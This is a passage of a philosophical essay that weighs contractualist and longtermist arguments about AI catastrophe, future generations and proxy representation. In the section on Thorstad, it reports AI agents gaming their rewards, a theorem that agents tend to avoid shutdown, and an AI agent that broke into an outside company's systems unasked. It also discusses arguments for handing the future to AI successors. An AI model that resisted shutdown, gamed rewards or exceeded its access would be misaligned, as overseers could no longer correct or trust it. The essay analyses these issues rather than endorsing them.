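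A contractualist who wants to help distant people would have to look for projects with a good chance of success. Curran suggests leaving money in trust, or paying for research and literacy in the hope of speeding up human progress. If progress arrived five years early, the total benefit over the centuries might be huge. But each person would be only slightly better off, so each claim would again be weak.

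Her case matters for AI only if a safety programme would change a future person's prospects about as little as the pill does. She chose 0.005% to represent how hard it is to control what happens over hundreds of thousands of years. Someone who thinks a few decisions this decade will determine whether humanity survives could reject that figure and keep the rest of her reasoning.

### The city under the volcano

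Curran raises a powerful objection to her own argument. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. The government can pay either for an engineering project that would protect them or for a treatment that would save Donald, a patient far away who will die without it. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, as the pill does, and the residents' risks are linked. But each resident's claim is 1/2,000 as strong as Donald's, so a contractualist must save Donald.

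Governments regularly prepare for disasters of this kind, and most people think they should, even though the money could save identifiable patients. If contractualists must condemn such preparations, that seems a reason to reject contractualism. Rejecting it would remove the basis for Curran's case against the claims of future people. She concedes that this implication is hard for a contractualist to accept, and offers two replies.

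One option is to judge whole programmes rather than single projects. A government protects many towns from floods, earthquakes and eruptions, and some of these disasters will almost certainly happen. It can therefore expect the programme to save somebody, even if it can't expect that of any single project, and the people saved have nearly full-strength claims ex post. The volcano in Curran's example is unlikely to erupt, so a programme made up only of such cases would have to protect about 6,000 cities, with independent risks, to have a 95% chance of saving at least one. Real programmes also deal with disasters that are much more likely. If each project changed the odds of catastrophe by only 0.005 percentage points, the programme would need about 60,000 projects, which Curran thinks is impractical.

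She admits that this reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a claim discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. The reply would also allow useless projects. If a disaster programme is already justified, a government could add a barrier on a river that never floods, and the enlarged programme would still be expected to save lives. The barrier would therefore be allowed as long as it took no money from people with equally strong claims.

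A defender of work on AI catastrophe can further object that nothing in the reply determines where one programme ends and another begins, so a government could put AI safety into the same national programme as its flood defences. If Curran required each project to be justified separately, the volcano project would fail too.

Her other reply is about why the chance of saving anyone is low. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives in an earthquake, and the only doubt is whether one will come. Such a building is more likely to be needed over a longer period. If the volcano's 0.05% were a yearly figure, the chance of an eruption would be about 5% over a century and 39% over a thousand years. Long-term efforts against catastrophe are different, she argues, because the doubt is whether they will have any lasting effect, and considering a longer period does not reduce that doubt.

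This distinction is sensible, but it does not explain the volcano case. If geologists knew that the danger would disappear for good next year, few people would tell the government to leave ten million residents exposed to a 0.05% risk this year. And over a thousand years, most of the people the project saved would be future residents. Curran calls it a "peculiar result" that contractualists could then favour some long-term projects.

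It is also unclear which side of the distinction AI falls on. A reliable way to shut down a dangerous system would resemble an earthquake-resistant building, since the main doubt would be whether anyone would ever need it. Research that may or may not produce such a method is closer to the long-term efforts Curran has in mind.

### Adding claims together

Anyone who thinks the government should protect the city might abandon the rule against aggregation, which forbids adding up many people's smaller claims to outweigh one larger claim. Ten million claims, each 1/2,000 as strong as Donald's, add up to 5,000 times his claim. The linked risks then no longer matter, and the hundred million people who need the pill take priority over Arthur.

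The drawback is that numbers could then override any claim a living person has. On the estimate of 100 trillion future people, a project that lowered each one's risk of an early death by 0.01 percentage points would save ten billion lives in expectation. That would outweigh the certain death of everyone now alive. It would also outweigh the claims of a whole country of people wrongly denied medical care by an automated system. Müller and Spielkamp objected to this kind of ranking. The problem with headaches also returns, since enough of them would now outweigh a death.

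Some philosophers allow only partial aggregation, in which smaller claims add up only if each is similar in moral significance to the competing claim. On this view, a great many people who would each lose a limb might outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches could. This would help the disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, because a claim discounted by 30% is close enough to Donald's to count. It does not help the pill or the volcano project, because a 0.05% chance of death is too far from certain death. Curran reports finding in other work that long-term projects are very uncompetitive under partial aggregation too.

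So a rule strict enough to protect Arthur and Donald from being outnumbered also leaves the city unprotected. Full aggregation protects the city, but a defender who adopts it has come very close to total utilitarianism. Critics who never agreed to add up claims can consistently reject its conclusion.

### What people now alive stand to lose

Curran remarks that if ex ante contractualists supported a long-term project, it would be because of the strong claims behind a related short-term one. Preventing an AI catastrophe could be such a project, because a catastrophe that prevented future generations by killing everyone would also kill the eight billion people alive now. They are necessary people, meaning that they exist whatever we choose, so their claim not to be killed raises no puzzle about identity or never existing.

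Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme would cut each living person's risk of death from AI from 10% to 9%. Each person would gain 200 times as much as from Curran's pill. For a thirty-year-old who could otherwise expect fifty more years, the programme would add half a year of life in expectation, while the pill would add about 22 hours. Across the whole living population, the programme would save 80 million lives in expectation.

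Disadvantaged people would share in this claim. A worker who labels disturbing images for low pay loses as much by being killed as the executive who commissioned the labels, and has less control over whether it happens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 international experts over three rounds in late 2025, points to the same imbalance. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. The critic originally complained that powerful people impose AI on others who had no part in the decision, and this complaint applies to the danger of being killed as much as to biased software.

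Even with these larger claims, Arthur's is still about a hundred times as strong as that of anyone the programme protects. A strict contractualist would therefore have to cure him rather than save the 80 million lives, a conclusion much harder to accept than the one in the volcano objection.

Many present AI harms are less severe than death, which makes the comparison closer. Suppose losing her benefits is as bad for a woman as losing one good year of life. Anyone who would gain half a year from the safety programme has a weaker claim, so without aggregation her claim takes priority. But half a year is close enough to a year that, under partial aggregation, the claims of everyone else alive could together outweigh hers. If each of them gained only 22 hours, their claims probably could not be combined in this way. The woman would also gain from the safety programme, but if she had to choose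 between it and her benefits, she might well choose her benefits.

A critic concerned with living people can accept this case for preventing AI catastrophe, which does not rely on the claims of future people. Those claims could strengthen the case if they succeed, but the case does not support the fifth step of the future-generations argument, that future people's claims come first. Unlike an argument from future people, this case gives no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would begin after everyone now alive had died, and little reason to prevent a painless extinction in which the last generation lived out its years in comfort.

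### How likely an AI catastrophe is

The strength of the claim depends on the size of the risk and on how much a programme could reduce it. Nobody can measure either directly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, explain that the usual methods fail because human extinction has no precedent, so researchers rely on expert judgement. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI in the coming century, and report that Ord meant his figures to be right only to an order of magnitude. They also consider total extinction very hard to bring about, because a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live.

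In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest surveys to ask about extinction. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered that question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high figures. The question also covers outcomes in which humans lose power but stay alive, so a person's risk of being killed could be lower.

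Before the public event at Harvard, the audience put the probability at about 50% on average, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the collective answer of 241 models to the survey question. Such models are trained on text that includes published surveys and interviews, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

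In September 2026, estimates of extinction risk by people inside AI companies reached a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

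Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That objection is fair if someone presents the figure as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Someone who refuses to use any figure must still decide how much to spend on prevention. Another difficulty is that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

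The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful for comparing claims because it defines the outcome and gives dates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, which already fits events poorly. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

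These figures include catastrophes that kill as few as a tenth of humanity, not only extinction. The table converts the forecasts for 2050 into a range for an average living person, from the case where a tenth of people die to the case where everyone does. It assumes, for illustration, that a programme removes one tenth of the risk.

| Source of the figure | Average person's risk of death | Reduction, in percentage points | Strength of claim compared with the pill case |
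|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 1 | 200 times |
| Rapid progress, by 2050 | 0.5% to 5% | 0.05 to 0.5 | 10 to 100 times |
| Slow progress, by 2050 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2 to 20 times |

Even in the slow scenario, living people would have stronger claims to the programme than anyone has to Curran's pill. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the programme removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a thousandth, people's claims would be no stronger than in the pill case, even if rapid progress put everyone's lives at risk.

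Some evidence suggests that experts think action can make a large difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. But a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The count also doesn't show how much each risk changed, since a fall from 11% to 9% is enough to remove a risk from it.

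Researchers can see a noticeable chance of catastrophe and still worry more about other things. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that the existential threat was not their main concern. A 5% chance of disaster may worry someone less than a harm they see every week.

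### Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking AI

High estimates usually rest partly on an argument that advanced AI systems will seek power over people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines Joe Carlsmith's version. The argument is roughly that powerful AI agents will become possible to build, that companies will have strong incentives to build them, and that agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to make than safe ones. On this argument, some of these agents will seek power, and humanity will eventually lose control for good.

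The argument relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that it often is, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would care so little about such things that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

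One attempt to show this starts from known training failures. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that nobody has shown such errors growing large enough to cause a catastrophe. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

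Others have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. In a well-known result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. It can enter a room that leads to several further states, or it can shut down, which is a single state it can never leave. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, most arrangements put the best reward somewhere the agent can reach only by staying switched on, so avoiding shutdown is usually the better policy. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

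Thorstad objects that counting possible arrangements of values reveals little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never equally likely to grow up with it. Training likewise makes some values much more probable than others. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. By the same counting method, most agents would prefer to go there. If they really would, there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If they would not, because a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states does not predict behaviour.

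Thorstad's objection to the theorem is stronger than his evidence from GPT-4o. A model that gives the right moral answer in conversation may still act differently when pursuing a task, and the OpenAI agent that broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026 did so without anyone asking it to. That incident fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so it does not fill the gap Thorstad identifies. But he sets a demanding standard by asking his opponents to show that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic power. With millions of agents in use, a few that sought such power might be enough to cause a catastrophe if people and other AI systems failed to stop them.

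His objections also don't cover every kind of catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also describe people using AI to fight more destructive wars, and AI advancing dangerous science faster than governments can respond. Neither requires power-seeking AI. A government could likewise use obedient AI to impose a lasting tyranny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040, though such regimes might not last.

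Thorstad argues that doubts about catastrophe make work on poverty, global health and the immediate harms of AI relatively more attractive. He offers no probability, so the size of the effect depends on how much his reader was relying on the arguments he criticises. Suppose a reader who accepts his criticisms lowers the invented 10% risk to 1%, and the programme still removes a tenth of the risk. Each living person's claim then falls from 200 times the claim in the pill case to 20 times, while the claim of the woman who lost her benefits does not change.

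## Who may speak for future people

Anyone who argues from the claims of future people has to say what those people would want, and none of them can confirm or correct it. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an invented ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks earlier generations for clean air and for taking difficult decisions on her behalf. A writer with other priorities could just as easily have had her thank them for cheap energy and fast computers.

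MacAskill asks the living to act as trustees for future people. Proxy representation would give a living person the job of speaking or voting on their behalf. Political theorists have proposed several ways to arrange this, and some countries have tried it.

### Seats, trustees, commissioners and lawsuits

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested in 1983 that legislatures should reserve seats for representatives of future generations, and Wolfe (2008), in *The Shadows of Future Generations*, credits them as the first scholars to do so. They wanted a handful of these representatives in each chamber of the US Congress. The president would appoint the representatives or the whole country would elect them, and they would do the same work as any other member.

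In 1996, Andrew Dobson proposed that only members of environmental groups could vote for representatives of future people or stand as candidates. He considered giving the extra vote to a random sample of voters instead, but nothing would stop them from using it for their own benefit. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, objects that Dobson's scheme would give environmentalists two votes and everyone else one, though Dobson suggested that environmentalists could give up their ordinary vote. Ekeli also points out that other people care about posterity, and that some of what future people inherit, such as public debt, is not an environmental matter. He adds that with 5 or 10 per cent of the seats, the representatives of future people could do little to restrain a short-sighted majority.

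The choice of electorate would matter just as much for AI. Representatives elected by AI safety organisations to speak for future people would presumably put preventing catastrophe first, while those elected by campaigners against biased software might say that future people need fair institutions most.

Ekeli would instead give new powers to ordinary legislators. A third of them could delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it one to two years later, if they could make an initial case that it might seriously harm posterity. A constitutional court would settle disputes about the evidence. Tremmel (2021), by contrast, thinks in *Four Branches Model of Government* that an office for future generations should be able to propose laws but not delay them, because this limit keeps the office democratically legitimate. For AI, a power to propose may also be more useful,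 because companies can train dangerous models without a new law, but a safety law has to pass before it can restrict them. Legislators who believed that faster AI would cure diseases could also use Ekeli's rule to delay a safety law, on the grounds that it would harm posterity.

Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, thinks it is a mistake to make representatives of future people resemble ordinary representatives, because future people are not constituents in the normal sense. He proposes independent trustees who would protect only later citizens' capacity to govern themselves. The less demanding version of his principle requires the living to leave their successors at least as much of this capacity as they have themselves, while the more demanding version requires them to leave as much as they can without reducing their own.

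Thompson models his trustees for future people on the tribunes of ancient Rome, whom the common people elected for fixed terms to protect their interests, and who answered to nobody while in office. Modern trustees could form a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens picked more or less at random. He tentatively suggests that they could suspend a government's action until judges reviewed it, and make governments justify any damage to the democratic powers of later generations.

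Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies tasked with bringing future generations' interests into the work of government or parliament. He found 25, of which 16 still existed. Nearly all can advise and publicise, but few can do much if politicians ignore them. Israel's parliamentary commissioner could temporarily block legislation, and Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. The speaker of the Israeli parliament appointed the commissioner after a public committee had nominated at least two candidates. In Wales, ministers appointed Sophie Howe as commissioner for a single seven-year term.

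People who sue on behalf of future generations appoint themselves as representatives. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born. American courts have been less receptive. Wolfe calls the results of such suits disappointing and cites the US Supreme Court's requirement that a plaintiff's harm be "actual or imminent", not conjectural. A claim about what AI may do to people born in 2100 would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

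| Form | Who appoints the proxy | What power the proxy has | Who can remove the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats, Kavka and Warren | The president or the national electorate | The same as any legislator | Voters at the next election, if the seats are elective |
| Reserved seats, Dobson | Members of environmental groups | Proposing and voting on laws | The same groups at the next election |
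| Trustees, Thompson | A lottery, or whoever selects the experts | Suspending decisions until judges review them; demanding justifications | Nobody until the term ends, if they follow the Roman model |
| Commissioners and ombudsmen | Parliament or government | Usually advice and monitoring; rarely delay or legal action | The state can abolish the office or leave it empty |
| Lawsuits | The people who sue | Asking a court for an order | Judges can refuse to hear them |

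### When nobody can dismiss the representative

Everyone in the table who can appoint or remove a proxy is alive now. Ordinary representatives who misjudge their constituents soon hear about it through letters, protests or defeat at the next election. But if a proxy misjudges the people of 2200, only people alive now can respond, and they may approve of the mistake because it benefits them.

Campos (2020) concludes in *Representing the Future* that future people cannot be politically represented. On his account, representation gives silent people a voice of their own and binds their representative to them by duties. When constituents consent to a representative or repudiate one, it is clear who they are and how the duties arise. But a self-declared representative of the distant future also creates the constituency, and could attribute anything to it. Campos is also unhappy with calling such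 a person a trustee or guardian, because a guardian stands above the ward, while a representative is supposed to speak for equals.

Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, goes further and denies that future people have actual interests for anyone to represent. He would instead build institutions on the concern living people have for their descendants. This puts the proxy in a more honest position, since living people can say whether the proxy has understood their concern. But it doesn't support an argument from exclusion, because the people the proxy represents already have votes.

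Kavka and Warren argued that future people can be represented, since lawyers already represent people who cannot instruct them, including the dead and the unborn beneficiaries of trusts. In their view, the people represented need only have interests that can be helped or harmed at some time, and the representative need only know enough to do better than guess. That seems right for a family trust, where a document sets out the lawyer's task and a court can check the accounts. An AI proxy would have no such document, and living people could judge its work only by their own ideas about what the future needs.

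A more promising reply limits what the proxy may say. In *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn concede that nobody knows whether future city-dwellers will care about wilderness, or how they will rank their priorities when they disagree. They therefore start from what any agent needs to pursue any purpose, such as life, health, food, shelter and freedom of action. Someone who wants to farm and someone who wants to write operas need all of these, so a proxy can defend them without guessing which life people will choose. Beyleveld and his co-authors think protecting rights to these things calls for different institutions from promoting whatever else future people may want.

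Thompson's trustees have an even narrower task, for a similar reason. If the living do not know what later citizens will need, they should at least make sure those citizens can decide for themselves. According to Rose, Israel's commissioner described his own work similarly, as keeping open the widest range of future choices.

This reply works well for some AI catastrophes. Without inventing an Ameerah, a proxy can say confidently that almost nobody born under a permanent tyranny would want to be unable to end it, and that survivors of a collapse would want food and medicine. Extinction is different because the list covers things people need if they exist, such as life and health, but not being brought into existence. Thompson's principle likewise assumes that there will be later citizens. To oppose extinction on behalf of people who would otherwise never be born, a proxy would have to go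 beyond the narrow task and rely on the disputed view that a person can lose something by never existing.

Campos instead proposes paying more attention to children. They are already subject to the laws, and he argues that they will later share many of their interests with children not yet born. He opposes letting parents vote on their behalf, partly because large families would gain extra votes and partly because parents would be unlikely to separate their children's interests from their own. Unlike Ameerah, a child who is six in 2026 can object, and before 2040 she will be able to vote against politicians who misjudged her interests, though politicians who act for her are protecting someone already alive.

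How much a proxy's lack of accountability matters depends on why people want one. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, separates two reasons. If the aim is a just distribution between generations, the proxy is a means to that end, and a society should get rid of it if it doesn't work or costs too much. If the aim is to make democracy include everyone it affects, the proxy is supposed to give future people a share of power, and it is hard to see how someone they can't choose or dismiss could do that. Beckman argues that nothing can give the unborn power to create or amend a constitution, so he thinks justice should guide concern for them instead. Defenders of the future-generations argument may accept this, since their argument is about justice. But judging whether a proxy has produced justice requires an account of what justice requires for future people,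 and the argument's critics and defenders disagree about that account.

### What happened to the Hungarian and Welsh offices

Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and gave the office more ways to influence decisions than almost any other body in Rose's survey. The office had constitutional status and was the only one in the survey that could take legal action. It lasted until 2011, and the deputy commissioner who replaced it in 2012 also has constitutional status but can reach the government only through a superior, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

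Israel's commissioner, the other unusually powerful proxy, lasted from 2001 to 2005. Nobody filled the post after that, although the law remained in force. Both offices disappeared amid political quarrels and changes of government. The four weakest bodies in the survey are also gone, but eight of the ten councils that bring together businesses, unions, campaigners and officials survive. Rose measured formal powers, not actual influence, and 25 cases are too few to prove much. Still, the pattern is consistent with living politicians treating a strong proxy as a rival and a very weak one as a waste of money.

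The Welsh commissioner's office has lasted ten years with weaker powers. Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner advises and monitors them. Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026) calls Wales the only country with such a statutory role, although Hungary still has its deputy commissioner. In the *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), the current commissioner, Derek Walker, credits the Welsh law with helping to bring about a United Nations declaration.

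Results in Wales have been mixed. Walker told the BBC that he had been "frustrated at progress", and the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* also reports that the Wales Audit Office warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change". His office's 2026 statement, *Future generations don't have a vote*, calls progress "slow and uneven" and asks the Welsh parliament to set up a Committee for the Future, as Finland's parliament has done. MacAskill also describes future people as having no vote, but the politicians Walker must persuade answer to current voters.

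In his strategy, *Cymru Can* (2024), Walker welcomes what AI might do for healthcare, transport and education, provided that its adoption supports human rights, wellbeing and fairness. In November 2026 he called for a pause in approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity soon backed him. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) describes the aim as stopping approvals until officials can fully assess the centres' combined environmental impact.

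Walker, whose job is to speak for the unborn, has used that position to press concerns about fairness, human rights and the environmental impact of data centres. Critics of present AI harms, who are on the other side of the dispute, share these concerns. This is weak evidence about what future people would want, since Walker knows no more about their wishes than anyone else, and a Welsh office can influence planning decisions far more easily than it can influence laboratories in California. But it shows that a defender of the future-generations argument cannot assume that whoever represents future people will put extinction first.

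### Slowing AI down and speeding it up for the same people

In the Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, the economy secretary promises to use AI to drive economic growth and to give people the skills to thrive in "an AI-shaped future". A minister could defend that plan on Ameerah's behalf as easily as Walker could defend the pause, because Ameerah would presumably like both a prosperous country and an unspoiled one.

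Both sides of the debate over the pace of AI development can also appeal to future people. Those who want to slow it down say future people would lose everything in a catastrophe, while those who want to speed it up can say every year of delay postpones cures and wealth for everyone who comes later. In Curran's example, faster progress brings a benefit of this second kind, which is large in total but small for each person.

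Limiting proxies to a few basic interests helps somewhat in choosing between these policies. A later government can end a pause, but perhaps nobody could reverse a loss of human control. A trustee who cares about later people's freedom to choose again therefore has a reason to oppose steps those people could not undo, even if waiting delays some benefits. This does not settle every case, because people who agree about the interest may disagree about the facts. Someone who expects a dictatorship to build advanced AI first if democracies pause could oppose the pause to prevent a lasting tyranny.

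Some people want to hand full control to AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking this view, describes a hypothetical public vote to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian who thought AI systems would make better decisions might think the vote locked in a worse future and release such systems anyway. Thompson's trustee would conclude the opposite, because later majorities could repeal the limits but probably could not take power back from AI.

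### Whether AI successors count as future people

*Suicidal Compassion* also asks whom the future should benefit. It criticizes total utilitarianism, which would count AI systems' well-being equally with that of humans if they could feel pleasure or pain. Such systems might far outnumber humans and get more happiness from the same energy. Giving them all the resources would then produce the most well-being, even if it left humans with none.

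The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call beings of this kind "super-beneficiaries". According to the essay, they describe a compromise in which the AI systems get 99.99% of resources and humanity keeps the rest. The essay also says that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and flourishing AI systems took over, only the second kind of disaster would have happened.

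Accelerationists reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, that the growth of intelligence matters more than happiness. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has called succession to AI inevitable and said that people should not resist it. On this view, whatever is most intelligent is the rightful heir to the future, and humans who slow AI down are standing in its way.

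It is hard to tell how common such opinions are. The essay relies on the impressions of one AI researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept humans dying out because they expect AI to be morally better, and one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. Much of the other evidence consists of friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect people at AI companies to effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of those people would endorse extinction. The essay gives better evidence that the argument for AI successors exists than that anyone runs a company according to it.

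Even so, the argument is a problem for anyone who relies on the number of future people. In the invented vote between ending humanity and continuing it, guardians for 20 billion later people cast 1,000 billion votes for humanity to continue. Suppose a third option would replace humanity with a trillion sentient AI systems, each with a life worth the same 50 units. Their guardians would cast 50,000 billion votes for replacement. Even if each of the 8 billion people now alive stood to lose 50 units and voted against it, humanity's side would have 1,400 billion votes, and replacement would win by about 36 to 1. Unbuilt AI systems are also as excluded as any human of the distant future, because they have no vote, no money and no way to protest.

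A defender could exclude AI systems by predicting that they will never feel anything and so will have no well-being to count. That may be true, but a prediction about machines nobody has built yet is a poor basis for a principle about whom justice protects. The list of basic interests doesn't exclude them either. Beyleveld and his co-authors derive it from the needs of agents, whom they define as beings able and disposed to pursue purposes they have chosen. They write about human rights, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might fit that definition.

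*Suicidal Compassion* recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. Parents may then put their own children before strangers, and humans may put humanity before machines. But a data worker on another continent is also a stranger, and so is a person born in the year 3000, who would have only the faintest connection to anyone alive today. A defender of the future-generations argument who used Eigenism to exclude AI successors would therefore also weaken the claims of distant future humans, who are most of the people the argument counts.

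One can also accept that sentient AI systems would have claims once they existed, but deny that they have any claim to be created. People would then owe decent treatment to any such systems they built, but would wrong no one by deciding not to build them, and could keep the world for humans without contempt for machines. Roberts and many contractualists apply the same principle to humans. Anyone who uses it to deny claims to unbuilt AI systems must also apply it to unconceived humans, who would then have no claim against extinction.

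## Whether the argument misuses the language of justice

Someone can care about future people and still object when MacAskill compares their cause with the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage. Those movements used words such as "disenfranchised" to make particular people give up power over others. A speaker who applies the word to the unborn can use it against living members of the groups that first needed it, for example by telling a badly paid data worker that future people are even more disenfranchised than she is. Future people will never contradict the speaker, who may be rich and powerful. The speaker may also leave out what has already happened to the worker's ancestors when considering the worst that could happen to humanity.

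The charge of appropriation combines complaints from several critics, and each complaint can be true or false separately. Some say the language of disenfranchisement fits only where one group oppresses another. Others say powerful people give up little, and none of their power, by speaking for the unborn. Still others say those who warn of a coming catastrophe overlook peoples who have already lived through the destruction of their world.

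### The critics and their targets

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary makes the most direct attack on the comparison with civil rights. She finds it "farcical" for MacAskill to suggest that longtermism brings a neglected concern for the future into social thought, because environmental and anti-racist movements have long fought for a just and livable future. She also thinks longtermists cannot properly see the injustices these movements oppose, because they compare outcomes by well-being, assessed from a standpoint outside any particular time or place. People who protest against racism or demand reparations are objecting to wrongs with a history, and in Crary's view nobody can grasp such a wrong without knowing that history.

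She criticizes longtermism in general. She discusses AI mainly as a danger that longtermists rank above climate change, and she suggests they may do so because AI looks like a problem they can tackle with the tools they already have.

Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, also writes about longtermism as a whole in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), though some passages concern AI. Torres cites an estimate by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that $100 spent on making superintelligence safe would do as much good as saving a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ more people could come to exist. Torres and Timnit Gebru focus on AI in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper presented on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They trace the ambition to build human-level AI to the eugenics movement, and argue that its backers talk of "safety"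 and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. Ozy Brennan replies in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the beliefs in the bundle as holding all of them, though plenty of people fear advanced AI without wanting to use technology to transcend human nature.

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury's 2020 article on "white apocalyptic visions" is about end-of-the-world literature in general. Much of the charge therefore needs adapting before it applies to an argument about AI.

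### Powerlessness without an oppressor

MacAskill's two phrases have different histories. Richard Nixon made "silent majority" famous in 1969, when he appealed to Americans who were not demonstrating against the Vietnam War, and the phrase does not come from a liberation movement. He set people who had said nothing against people who were marching, and critics fear that talk of future generations will do much the same. "Disenfranchised" does belong to the history of suffrage, where it describes what one group does to another, as when men refused women the vote and gained from refusing it.

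Nobody is denying the unborn a vote that they could otherwise cast. In a passage quoted in *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, MacAskill accepts that the living cannot give future people "genuine political power". But in the same passage he calls for an end to "the tyranny of the present over the future". That phrase implies that everyone alive today is a tyrant, the data worker as much as her employer. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a similar objection, that writing about humanity as a single agent hides how unequally people share responsibility. They also cite the argument that a few nations in the Global North do most to produce the risks of advanced AI, while countries everywhere bear them.

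*What We Owe the Past* makes a related criticism of MacAskill's long chapter on how Britain abolished slavery. The chapter dwells on Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery, and mentions the resistance of enslaved people only in passing. It also leaves out Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace, which his biographer Marcus Rediker treats as part of the same struggle. The chapter therefore presents abolition as a story of persuasive individuals changing other people's values. Told this way, abolition is easier to compare with the cause of future people, who can have advocates like Lay but cannot resist for themselves. Enslaved people revolted and suffragettes went to prison, so extending their movements to the unborn leaves out those who fought for their own rights and includes only sympathetic outsiders.

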